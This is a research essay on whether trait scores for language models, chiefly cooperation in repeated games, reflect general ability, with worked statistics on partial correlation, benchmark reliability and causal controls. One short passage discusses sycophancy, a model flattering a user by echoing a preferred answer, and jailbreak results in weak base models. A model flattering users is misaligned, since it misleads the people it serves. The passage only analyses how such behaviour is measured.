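Strategic behaviour shows a similar split. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played similarly when they had to coordinate, compete or reason several steps ahead. Their coordination rates, for example, all fell between 62% and 85%. They differed much more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates in these games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

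Affonso reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning capability or generation does. The trends over time support this. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models are generally more able, so if ability alone determined cooperation, both lines should have moved in the same direction.

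Comparisons between the frontier models and the rest are less reliable. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and played each match-up once. The other 16 also played one another, with five trials per match-up. The choice of opponents matters because some models respond strongly to them. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, but in about 31% against one that cooperates 30% of the time. Anthropic's two smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, but their opponents included other models, so their 30-point gap with the frontier Claude models may not be entirely due to ability.

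The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is too large to explain in this way. After its opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem also doesn't affect the trends in OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models, because all of those models belong to the group of 16.

Affonso proposes that models learn strategic reasoning from similar pretraining text, while each developer's later training shapes cooperation. If so, cooperation is partly separate from general ability, but the developer could still be a common cause of cooperation and success.

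Kumar and colleagues measured how cooperation varied with model size across their 41 models. They placed each model's play on a scale from 0, the best outcome for the players as a whole, to 1, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. A tenfold increase in parameters moved play 0.058 towards the cooperative end, with a 95% credible interval from 0.016 to 0.099. (The text of the paper gives 0.051.) This effect is modest, although they call size the dominant predictor of cooperation. The estimated gap between the Granite 4 and Gemma 4 families, after accounting for size, is 0.196, more than three times the effect of a tenfold increase in size. Scores on MATH-500, a test of mathematical problem solving, had no clear relation to cooperation after accounting for size.

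### Different tendencies or misunderstood rules?

A trait score may rise or fall with general ability because more able models really behave differently, or because weaker models get misleading scores when they don't understand the test.

Behaviour in the last round of a repeated game may be a real difference between models, since able models can play it differently. A player who cooperates in the last round can't be rewarded for it later, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth and last. It seems to have understood the rules and acted on them. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply this kind of reasoning.

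A weak model can look well behaved because it misunderstands the user. A model has to work out which answer a user prefers before it can flatter them by repeating it, so a model that can't do this will look independent. The strong negative correlation for jailbreaks among base models may have a similar cause. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, and a weak one may pass because it can't write a usable answer to a harmful request.

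The clearest case comes from three of the cooperation games that Kumar and colleagues used, each with ten players. In Weakest-Link, players choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the lowest effort in the game minus their own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 10. In the common-pool game, players take between 0 and 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and shared equally. If nobody takes anything, each player receives 30 tokens, whereas if everyone takes 10, each ends up with only 10. In Collective Risk, players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and must together contribute 100 tokens over the whole game to avoid a possible loss of all their savings. A fair share is 1 token per round. (The paper gives 1.25, which would be right for eight players.)

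| Game and choice | Best for the group | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | 10 | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | 0 | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 |
| Collective Risk: tokens given per round | About 1 | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 |

The small models' habit of choosing a number near the top of the scale explains their results in all three games. It makes them look like ideal partners in Weakest-Link and the greediest possible players in the common-pool game. It also makes them look generous in Collective Risk, but ten players who each gave 9 tokens per round would contribute 900 tokens when 100 were enough. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between the games.

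This makes a high score in Weakest-Link hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues found that 64% of models came close to the best outcome for the group in that game, compared with fewer than 1% in the common-pool game. Some of the 64% may have chosen high effort because it is rewarded if everyone chooses it, while others may just have picked a big number. Designers of personality questionnaires word some questions in reverse for the same reason, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't get an extreme score. Comparing Weakest-Link with the common-pool game serves the same purpose, because a cooperative player should choose a high number in the first and a low number in the second.

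Unclear instructions could also mislead able models. In the public goods game, another of the six, players decide how to divide ten tokens, including how much to give to their group. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the size of each player's group as eight and the total number of players as ten, although the standard game has two groups of five. A model that reads the rules carefully would therefore miscalculate the return on giving to its group. A few questions about the payoffs before each game would show which models understood them.

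A general benchmark also does not reliably identify the models that misread a game. Qwen3-8B scored 87.4 on MATH-500 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.8, yet Qwen3-8B was the one that chose almost the maximum in all three games. It may have had the mathematical skill to work out the payoffs but not used it, or it may tend to choose large numbers. That tendency could be a stable trait, but it would be a different trait from cooperation.

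## What does a general-ability control remove, and what does it leave behind?

When general ability might explain why a trait predicts an outcome, researchers usually add benchmark scores to the analysis and check whether the trait still predicts it. Kumar and colleagues control for three benchmarks, model size, and whether the model is a thinking variant (a version that reasons at length before it answers). The game scores still predict how good the reports are, and they conclude in the abstract that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability". That conclusion depends on the benchmarks measuring ability well, because a control removes only the part of ability that the control score can predict.

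### Correlating the remainders

To control for a benchmark score, the analyst fits one line that predicts the trait from the score and another that predicts the outcome from the score. For each model, she subtracts the predicted trait and outcome from the actual values, which leaves two remainders. The correlation between the trait remainders and the outcome remainders across models is the partial correlation between trait and outcome.

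In the earlier case, ability correlates 0.7 with both the trait and the outcome and is the only reason they correlate at 0.49. If an analyst can measure ability perfectly, she predicts that a model one standard deviation above average in ability will be 0.7 standard deviations above average on both the trait and the outcome. If the model actually scores 1.2 on the trait and 0.8 on the outcome, its remainders are 0.5 and 0.1. Because only ability links the trait to the outcome, a model with a large trait remainder is no more likely than any other to have a large outcome remainder, and the partial correlation is zero.

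The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With T for the trait, Y for the outcome and B for the benchmark,

partial correlation = (r_TY − r_TB × r_YB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_YB²))

The numerator takes away the correlation that the benchmark accounts for. The denominator rescales the result, because remainders vary less than the original scores.

Most studies report regression coefficients instead of partial correlations, and for these there is a matching formula for the error that a missing control causes. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, write it as

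estimated coefficient = true coefficient + γ × δ

γ is the difference in the outcome for each unit of the missing variable, among cases with the same trait score and the same controls. δ is the difference in the missing variable for each unit of the trait, among cases with the same controls. The product γδ is the omitted-variable bias, which Cinelli and Hazlett suggest remembering as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". Without any control, γ and δ are both 0.7 in the example, so the bias is 0.49. A benchmark control reduces the bias by reducing δ. Models with different trait scores usually differ in ability, but they should differ much less in ability if they have the same benchmark score.

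### What a noisy benchmark leaves behind

No benchmark measures ability perfectly. Its reliability, for this purpose, is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from ability. The rest comes from things like the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt and luck. With a reliability of 0.8, the benchmark correlates √0.8, or about 0.894, with ability. Its correlation with the trait, and also with the outcome, is then 0.7 × 0.894, or 0.626. The partial correlation is

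(0.49 − 0.626²) / (1 − 0.626²) = 0.098 / 0.608 = 0.16

| Reliability of the benchmark | Its correlation with trait and with outcome | Numerator | Denominator | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.510 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.626 | 0.098 | 0.608 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.32 |
| 0 (no control) | 0 | 0.490 | 1 | 0.49 |

The trait has no effect on the outcome in any of these rows. The correlation that remains after an imperfect control is residual confounding, which arises because models with the same benchmark score can still differ in ability. At a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation of ability among these models is 0.45, compared with 1 among all models. Those that are more able than their score suggests tend to have more of the trait and better outcomes than the score predicts, and those that are less able tend to have less of both. In the omitted-variable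 formula, the control reduces δ from 0.7 to 0.23, and 0.7 × 0.23 is again 0.16.

Testing more models doesn't help, because the estimate approaches 0.16 instead of zero. If a study of 41 models found a partial correlation of exactly 0.16, its 95% interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.45, and its researchers would probably say they had found nothing. With the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.26 for 400 models and from 0.13 to 0.19 for 4,000. The largest study would look like overwhelming evidence that the trait matters beyond ability, even though the trait doesn't.

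### Ice cream and swimming pools

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, argue that this error is common throughout the social sciences. Researchers there often claim incremental validity, meaning that a new measure improves prediction beyond existing measures. The regression tests a claim about measured scores, but the researchers usually draw conclusions about the latent variables behind the scores.

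Westfall and Yarkoni's main example uses simulated data for 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which therefore correlate at 0.49 (coincidentally the same figure as in the ability example). Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. They then replace the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt, on a seven-point scale with a reliability of 0.4. After controlling for these ratings, ice cream sales and deaths still correlate at 0.33. When they repeat the simulation 10,000 times, they find a spurious partial correlation 92% of the time.

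They also calculated how often a standard significance test would wrongly find a separate contribution from the predictor. If the control were perfect, this would happen 5% of the time. In the cases below, the predictor and the control have the same reliability.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with predictor and outcome | False findings, reliability 0.8 | False findings, reliability 0.4 |
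|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the confounder gets weaker, because the larger samples make very small remaining correlations detectable. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the error rate usually peaks at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. With even less reliable measures, all the correlations become too weak to detect. The error rate may not fall in this way in studies of AI models, because researchers can run a game hundreds of times and measure the trait very precisely. A worse benchmark then always leaves more of the false correlation behind, as in the first table.

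Two noisy measures of the same thing can each predict an outcome when the other is in the regression, because each contains some information that the other lacks. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from such a result that the measures capture different things. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the single variable behind them correlates 0.5 with the outcome, and the sample size is 300. Researchers would wrongly find two separate contributions more than 65% of the time. The same problem affects the claim that cooperation is distinct from general ability. If playing the games well mostly took careful reading and arithmetic, game scores and benchmark scores could each predict report quality in the same regression while measuring the same ability.

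### Correcting for noise in the control

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling. Like factor analysis, this method infers ability from several benchmarks and uses their agreement to estimate how noisy each one is. It simultaneously estimates how the outcome depends on the trait and on latent ability, which replaces any single benchmark score as the control.

They tried this on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Both measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. They still found many behaviours that both versions seemed to predict separately when they used ordinary regression, but almost none when they used the structural model.

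An analyst with only one benchmark can't estimate its reliability this way, but she can assume a value and see how the answer changes. In the example where the true reliability is 0.8, assuming 0.8 gives the correct partial correlation of zero, while assuming 0.9 gives 0.10 and 0.7 gives −0.16. If the sign changes within the range of plausible reliabilities, she can't answer the question from the data. Westfall and Yarkoni do the same for honesty-humility, a trait that only one of their two questionnaires measures. It predicts illegal drug use beyond the other traits only if the reliability of the scores is at least 0.78, and their estimates of that reliability from the data average 0.74.

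A correct analysis also needs far more data. Suppose the confounding is strong (correlations of about 0.7) and the trait's true partial correlation with the outcome is 0.3. According to Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting that partial correlation four times out of five takes about 80 observations with a perfect control, 180 with a reliability of 0.8, and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.2, the figures are about 200, 400 and 2,300. Few studies of AI traits include even 80 models.

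Kumar and colleagues' statistical model allows for measurement error, but only in the game scores. It treats each score as a noisy measure of the AI model's true disposition and estimates the noise from the spread between repeated games. It treats the benchmark scores as exact. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, the reliability of the control is what matters for false findings, and Bayesian models have the same problem unless they explicitly account for measurement error.

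Correcting only the trait scores for noise can enlarge a false result. If the game scores have a reliability of 0.5, the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, and ability is again the only link, the uncorrected partial correlation is 0.10. A perfect correction for noise in the game scores raises it to 0.16, because that noise had weakened the correlation produced by residual confounding.

In the cooperation study, this correction probably changes little because the game scores are already precise. Their standard errors are at most about a quarter of the standard deviation between models, so noise makes up at most about 6% of the variance in any score. That figure covers only chance differences between repeated games, not a model's habits, such as picking a high number in every game.

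### The control scores in the cooperation study

Kumar and colleagues publish every control score and its source, so readers can check how well the scores measure ability. The regression uses three benchmarks, which are MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following checkable instructions). Kumar and colleagues also collected scores on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) but left them out of the regression. Some of the scores are shown below.

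| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (not a control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.7 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 56.7 | 85.0 | 97.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.4 | 84.7 | 89.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.5 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.5 | 91.5 | 51.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.2 | 85.4 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
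| gpt-oss-20b | 54.0 | 30.1 | 72.6 | 71.5 |

The scores come from developers' technical reports and web pages and from the researchers' own tests, and developers don't all test in the same way. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same scores on the other three benchmarks but are 13 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which is about 0.7 standard deviations. The MMLU-Pro score for Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from the web page for an updated version of the model, while the score for Qwen3-32B comes from the original technical report, so much of the gap may reflect the difference in sources.

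IFEval has a similar problem because it has no single standard score. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports four. Two give the percentage of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and two give the percentage of individual instructions it followed. Each pair has a strict and a loose version. A model that follows two of the three instructions in a prompt gets no credit for that prompt on the first measure, but two-thirds on the second. Kumar and colleagues label their column strict prompt accuracy, but developers may publish a different score. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, gives the average of all four.

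Another difficulty is that Kumar and colleagues give thinking and non-thinking variants with the same weights the same MMLU-Pro score, on the grounds that it measures the underlying model. But thinking can greatly affect how capable the report-writing agents are. It raises Qwen3-8B's GPQA Diamond score by 22.7 points and Qwen3-14B's by 9.2. The regression includes a yes-or-no variable for thinking, but this makes the same adjustment for every thinking model, so it can't capture the difference between these two gains. For Granite 4.0 H Tiny, all the benchmark scores are the same with and without thinking.

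The strangest score is the 30.1 on IFEval for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers measured it themselves, and it is 3.9 standard deviations below the average of the 41 models. The next-lowest score is 54.5, for two models with a billion parameters or fewer. Yet OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b gets 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, close to the scores of much larger models in the study. A model that does this well is unlikely to be so much worse than a tiny model at following instructions such as a word limit.

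The test software is a more likely cause. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to use OpenAI's own message format, but common software converts messages into a different one. According to *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026), nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's published scores for the model with tools. Mavrin reproduced them using software that kept the native format and supplied tools like those from the model's training. That work didn't cover IFEval, but it makes a formatting problem plausible. The model's MMLU-Pro score of 54.0, also from the researchers' own test, looks low too, since other models with about 70% on GPQA Diamond mostly score between 76 and 79.

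The gpt-oss-20b score alone accounts for about 38% of the variance in IFEval across the 41 models, or about a fifth if each model is weighted by the number of conditions (combinations of task, budget and other settings) its teams worked under. It can therefore strongly affect the estimated link between instruction-following and report quality, and so how much the control removes from every other model. Rerunning the regression without gpt-oss-20b, or with a corrected score, would be an easy check.

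### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark also stops working as a control when many models score near the maximum. In the cooperation study, 13 of the 41 models score 90 or more on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scores 97.4 on it and Qwen3.6-27B scores 92.8, but Qwen3-8B is about 26 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 30 behind on MMLU-Pro. MATH-500 can still separate weak models from good ones, but it is little help in ranking the good ones. Controlling for it therefore leaves most of the confounding among the strongest models. IFEval has a milder version of the problem, with 22 models between 80 and 90.

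MATH-500 has errors at the lower end as well. Qwen3.5-9B scores 51.2, below the 55.2 of the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, even though it beats that model by almost 60 points on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. A limit on answer length could produce such a score by cutting off a model's reasoning before it reaches a result, and so could software that fails to find the answer in the text.

Scores can also be wrong because of contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training text. Contamination can raise a model's score without raising its ability, so the analysis compares it with models that are more able. Its trait and outcome will then both tend to be lower than its score predicts, which adds to the residual confounding, as random noise does. Contamination can be worse than random noise if a developer's models were trained on questions from several benchmarks, because all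 their control scores will then be too high at once.

### One benchmark, several, or a composite

Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise that is specific to each. If k benchmarks each have reliability ρ and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of their average is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, the average of three benchmarks has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of ten has 0.91. In the example where only ability links trait and outcome, the false partial correlation falls from 0.32 with one benchmark to 0.19 with three and 0.08 with ten. Averaging doesn't remove errors that benchmarks share, such as those from widespread contamination or from software that mishandles one model's messages.

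The three benchmarks in the cooperation study are only moderately correlated. Across the 41 models, MMLU-Pro correlates about 0.56 with each of the other two, and IFEval correlates about 0.32 with MATH-500. If all three were equally good measures of one ability, their average would have a reliability of about 0.73. Confounding as strong as in the example would then leave a partial correlation of about 0.2. The actual regression might remove more of the confounding, since it weights each benchmark separately and includes model size, but it might remove less if none of the three benchmarks is a good measure of the ability that matters for writing reports in teams.

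Kumar and colleagues left out GPQA Diamond because it correlated 0.87 with MMLU-Pro. Researchers often drop a variable for this reason, because two very similar controls make it hard to estimate a separate coefficient for each. But the study does not need separate coefficients for its controls. A second measure of nearly the same ability helps average out the errors in the first, and a structural model uses the agreement between them to estimate reliability. Combining the two scores would have kept that information while avoiding two overlapping controls.

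By putting benchmarks into a regression one by one instead of combining them into a composite, researchers can control for several abilities, such as knowledge and coding, and estimate their weights from the data. With few models, though, the weights are imprecise and can be hard to interpret. In the cooperation study, a higher MMLU-Pro score is associated with lower quality and completeness once the other variables are in the regression. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU-Pro overlaps with model size and the game scores. The result probably doesn't mean that knowing more makes a team's reports worse.

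A composite takes up only one coefficient and can cover a wider range of ability. Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index so that it could still compare models after individual benchmarks became saturated. It combines benchmarks of different difficulty, because easy ones distinguish between weak models and hard ones between strong models. But a single score doesn't adjust for any confounder it doesn't track, such as skill at long computer tasks. For the cooperation study, a composite plus a direct measure of such a skill would probably be a better control than any of the study's three benchmarks alone.

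Differences in general ability that the control missed would explain some of the study's results more easily than others. In the O-Ring game, players take tokens from a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that took more tokens wrote less accurate, lower-quality and less complete reports. If more able models take fewer tokens, the remaining differences in ability could produce all three results. In the Weakest-Link game, models that put in more effort wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were lower in quality and less complete. An ability that improves reports in every respect would push all three results in the same direction, so it couldn't produce this pattern on its own.

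### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No set of controls is certain to be complete, but researchers can calculate how much confounding would overturn their result. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value does this for a regression coefficient. It is the smallest share of the remaining variance that a hidden confounder would have to explain, equally in the trait and the outcome, to reduce the estimated coefficient to zero. The remaining variance is what the controls leave unexplained in the trait, and what the controls and the trait together leave unexplained in the outcome.

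It requires only two numbers from an ordinary regression table. One is the t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The other is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With f = t/√(degrees of freedom),

robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose that a researcher averages the reports for each of 41 models and runs a regression with one row per model. Six game scores, five controls and an intercept make 12 coefficients, which leaves 29 degrees of freedom. (This treats the 41 models as independent, which related models are not.) If one game has an invented t-value of 2.5, then f is 2.5/√29, or 0.464, and f² is 0.2155. The robustness value is

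½(√(0.0464 + 0.8621) − 0.2155) = 0.37

A hidden confounder that explained about 37% of the remaining variance in both the trait and the outcome would therefore reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained less of both would leave some of the estimate. By Cinelli and Hazlett's stricter version of the formula, a confounder that explained only about 7% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A confounder that explained all the remaining variance in the outcome would need to explain only about 18% of the remaining variance in the trait to reduce the estimate to zero.

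The calculation should use one row per model, even though the study has thousands of runs. Trait scores differ only between models, so a hidden variable can bias their coefficient only through differences between models. A regression on single runs also contains variation between runs of the same model, which no such confounder can explain. The usual formula doesn't account for this limit, so it makes the result look more fragile than it is (Strezhnev, 2026, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*). If differences between models made up 30% of the remaining variance in the outcome, the usual formula applied to single runs would give a robustness value of 22% in the example instead of 37%. Strezhnev's correction divides f by the square root of that share, here √0.3. In a published study of sea-level rise and attitudes to climate policy, the correction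 raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

A high robustness value also doesn't imply strong statistical evidence. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a study of whether being injured in attacks made people in Darfur more favourable to peace. The t-value is 4.18, well above 2.5, but with 783 degrees of freedom the robustness value is only 13.9%. In a small study, the estimated effect must be larger to reach a given t-value, so only a stronger confounder could explain it away. But the estimate is also more likely to be large by chance.

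Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for deciding whether 13.9% or 37% is reassuring, since that depends on which confounders are plausible. They suggest comparing the hidden confounder with a control known to be important. In Darfur, the attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably among the strongest influences on who suffered harm. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes but only 1% of that in exposure to harm, so it would be too weak to remove the effect.

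For AI models, the natural comparison is with a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, but that comparison is harder to interpret. The main hidden confounder is the part of ability that the benchmarks don't measure, so it is closely related to the controls. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) notes that earlier methods of this kind can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls correlate with the missing variable. More generally, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says that judging whether a damaging confounder is plausible is one of the hardest parts of a sensitivity analysis.

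The example with ability correlations of 0.7 gives a rough idea of how much confounding is plausible. After controlling for a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8, the unmeasured part of ability explains about 16% of the remaining variance in the trait and 14% in the outcome. With a reliability of 0.5, the figures are 32% and 25%, and a confounder that strong would remove about three-quarters of the estimate with a t-value of 2.5. A robustness value of 37% therefore gives good protection against the ability that a reliable set of benchmarks would miss, but little against the ability that an unreliable set would miss.

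## Should instruction-following be held constant?

IFEval, one of the three benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues use as controls, consists of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. A model can write an excellent essay and still fail because the essay is too short. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats instruction-following as a skill separate from mathematical, common-sense and logical reasoning.

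The tasks in the cooperation study require a lot of instruction-following. In the games, models must reply only with valid JSON, a structured text format that software can read. In the public goods game, a player's token allocations must also total exactly 10. The science teams, which work one after another on the same report, have many more rules. Each agent has a role, and each team must save its work under a fixed name so that the next team can find it. Agents must call a tool to signal that they have finished, and once less than 15% of the shared budget remains, they must do so immediately, whatever state the work is in. The completeness score depends on how many of seven required sections the report contains.

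A model that ignores instructions could get an odd score in the games and also spoil the report, even if it is no less cooperative than other models. Kumar and colleagues add IFEval, a test of instruction-following, as a control when they test whether the games predict report quality beyond general ability. But following instructions may also be part of how a cooperative model helps its team, and in that case the control removes part of the effect of cooperation.

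### Good and bad controls

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) use 18 small causal diagrams to show when adding a variable to a regression moves the estimate closer to the causal effect and when it moves the estimate further away. A good set of controls blocks every route that makes the trait and the outcome correlate without the trait affecting the outcome. It also leaves open every route by which the trait does affect the outcome, and opens no new false routes. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Krishnan and Feuerriegel (2026) argue that many questions about evaluating language models are causal, but that researchers in the field seldom use causal methods.

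Textbooks often advise analysts to control for variables settled before the trait and to leave out those that come after it. Cinelli and colleagues give exceptions to both parts of this rule. The rule is also hard to apply to language models, because a model's cooperativeness and its instruction-following come out of the same training, and researchers measure both on the finished model.

With standardised scores, the coefficient of the trait T for the outcome Y, controlling for instruction-following I, is

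(r_TY − r_TI × r_YI) / (1 − r_TI²)

Using Wright's rule, we can calculate the correlations from the arrow strengths, and then the effect of the control in each diagram. The strengths below are invented, except for 0.58, which is the correlation between IFEval and general ability that Ren and colleagues measured among chat models.

| Role of instruction-following | Arrows | True effect of trait | Estimate without control | Estimate with control |
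|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause of trait score and outcome | I → T 0.5, I → Y 0.6, T → Y 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Proxy for ability | Ability → T 0.7, ability → Y 0.7, ability → I 0.58 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mediator | T → I 0.6, I → Y 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Common effect of trait and ability | T → I 0.5, ability → I 0.5, ability → Y 0.6, T → Y 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The estimate falls in all four rows. This brings it closer to the truth if instruction-following is a common cause or a proxy, but further from the truth if it is a mediator or a common effect. A researcher therefore can't conclude that the control was needed just because a coefficient shrinks after adding IFEval.

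### When controlling helps

Instruction-following is a common cause if it affects both how a model plays and how well its team works. For example, the prompt for Weakest-Link includes the remark that everyone does best when all players choose 10. An obedient model might treat this as an instruction and choose 10, and the same obedience would later help it save its files under the right names. Controlling for instruction-following removes the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 that it adds to the association and leaves the true effect of 0.20.

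The control can also work if instruction-following has no effect on the games. Suppose a developer's later training makes a model both more cooperative and better at following instructions, but only the improved instruction-following makes its reports better. Every non-causal route between cooperation and report quality then runs through instruction-following, so holding it constant blocks them. Cinelli and colleagues classify such a variable as a good control even though it is not itself a common cause.

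If IFEval is only a proxy for general ability, controlling for it helps much less. In the table, it reduces a false estimate from 0.49 to only 0.39, because models with the same IFEval score still differ widely in ability. A good composite of general benchmarks would reduce the false estimate further, and also controlling for IFEval would then make little difference.

If instruction-following affects the trait score but not the outcome, for instance because a game requires a strict format and the later task doesn't, controlling for it would enlarge any confounding by ability that the other controls had missed. Suppose that this confounding adds 0.30 to the estimate and that instruction-following accounts for 36% of the variance in game scores. Controlling for instruction-following would increase the bias to 0.30 / (1 − 0.36), or 0.47, because it removes variation in the trait score that had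 nothing to do with ability. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. It is unlikely to be a serious problem in the cooperation study, where the team tasks are full of instructions.

### A real effect that disappears

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Instruction-following could mediate the effect of cooperation because it depends partly on disposition. A model may be able to keep to a word limit or a budget rule and still not do so. Training that makes a model more considerate of its partners might also make it more careful to follow the rules they depend on, and so improve its reports.

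Suppose that 200 models, half of them cooperative, work in teams, and that cooperation improves reports only by making models follow instructions.

| | Cooperative models | Uncooperative models | Difference in good reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions well | 80 models, 70% good reports | 20 models, 70% good reports | 0 |
| Follow instructions badly | 20 models, 30% good reports | 80 models, 30% good reports | 0 |
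| All | 62% good reports | 38% good reports | 24 points |

Making an uncooperative model cooperative raises its chance of following instructions well from 20% to 80%. Following them well raises the share of good reports by 40 points, so the effect of cooperation is 0.6 × 40, or 24 points. But a researcher who compares only models that follow instructions equally well finds no difference. She would conclude that cooperation doesn't matter, and a developer who believed her would miss a gain of 24 points.

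The same table could arise if instruction-following were a common cause. Models that follow instructions well would tend to look cooperative in the games and also write better reports, but making a model more cooperative would not change its reports. The comparison within each row would then give the right answer, and none of the 24 points would be an effect of cooperativeness. Since both explanations produce the same table, no analysis of it can show which is correct.

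Whether controlling for instruction-following is a mistake also depends on the question. A developer wants the total effect, since training a model to cooperate would also improve its instruction-following. Someone who asks whether cooperation helps teams other than through instruction-following wants the direct effect, which is the effect of changing cooperation while instruction-following stays fixed. In the mediator example, the direct effect is zero, and the controlled analysis correctly finds this.

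Noise in the control preserves part of the real effect when the control is a mediator, whereas with a confounder it leaves part of the bias. With the causal arrows from the mediator row of the earlier table, controlling for a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 would leave 0.08 of the real effect of 0.30, while controlling for a noiseless benchmark would remove all of it.

### Creating a false association

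Instruction-following may also be a collider, a common effect of two variables. Suppose that a cooperative disposition and ability both raise IFEval scores but are unrelated to each other, and that ability also improves reports. A simple comparison of trait and outcome is then correct, because nothing confounds it. Controlling for IFEval biases the comparison, because among models with the same score, the less cooperative ones usually have greater ability and therefore write better reports. In the arrow table, this turns a true benefit of 0.10 into an apparent harm of 0.10.

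Cinelli and colleagues give a medical example. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, the babies of smokers die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which can be more dangerous. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of these other problems, so the reversal doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

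A variable can be a mediator and a collider at once. Take the arrows from the mediator row and add ability, with an effect of 0.5 on instruction-following and 0.6 on report quality. The trait still has a real effect of 0.30, all of it through instruction-following, but the controlled estimate is now

(0.30 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28

This is wrong even as an estimate of the direct effect, which is zero.

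Controlling for ability as well would solve the collider problem, because the false route from the trait to the outcome passes through ability. Cinelli and colleagues note more generally that whether a control is good can depend on the other controls used with it. The general benchmarks in the cooperation study therefore partly protect against collider bias from IFEval, but only as far as they measure the relevant ability.

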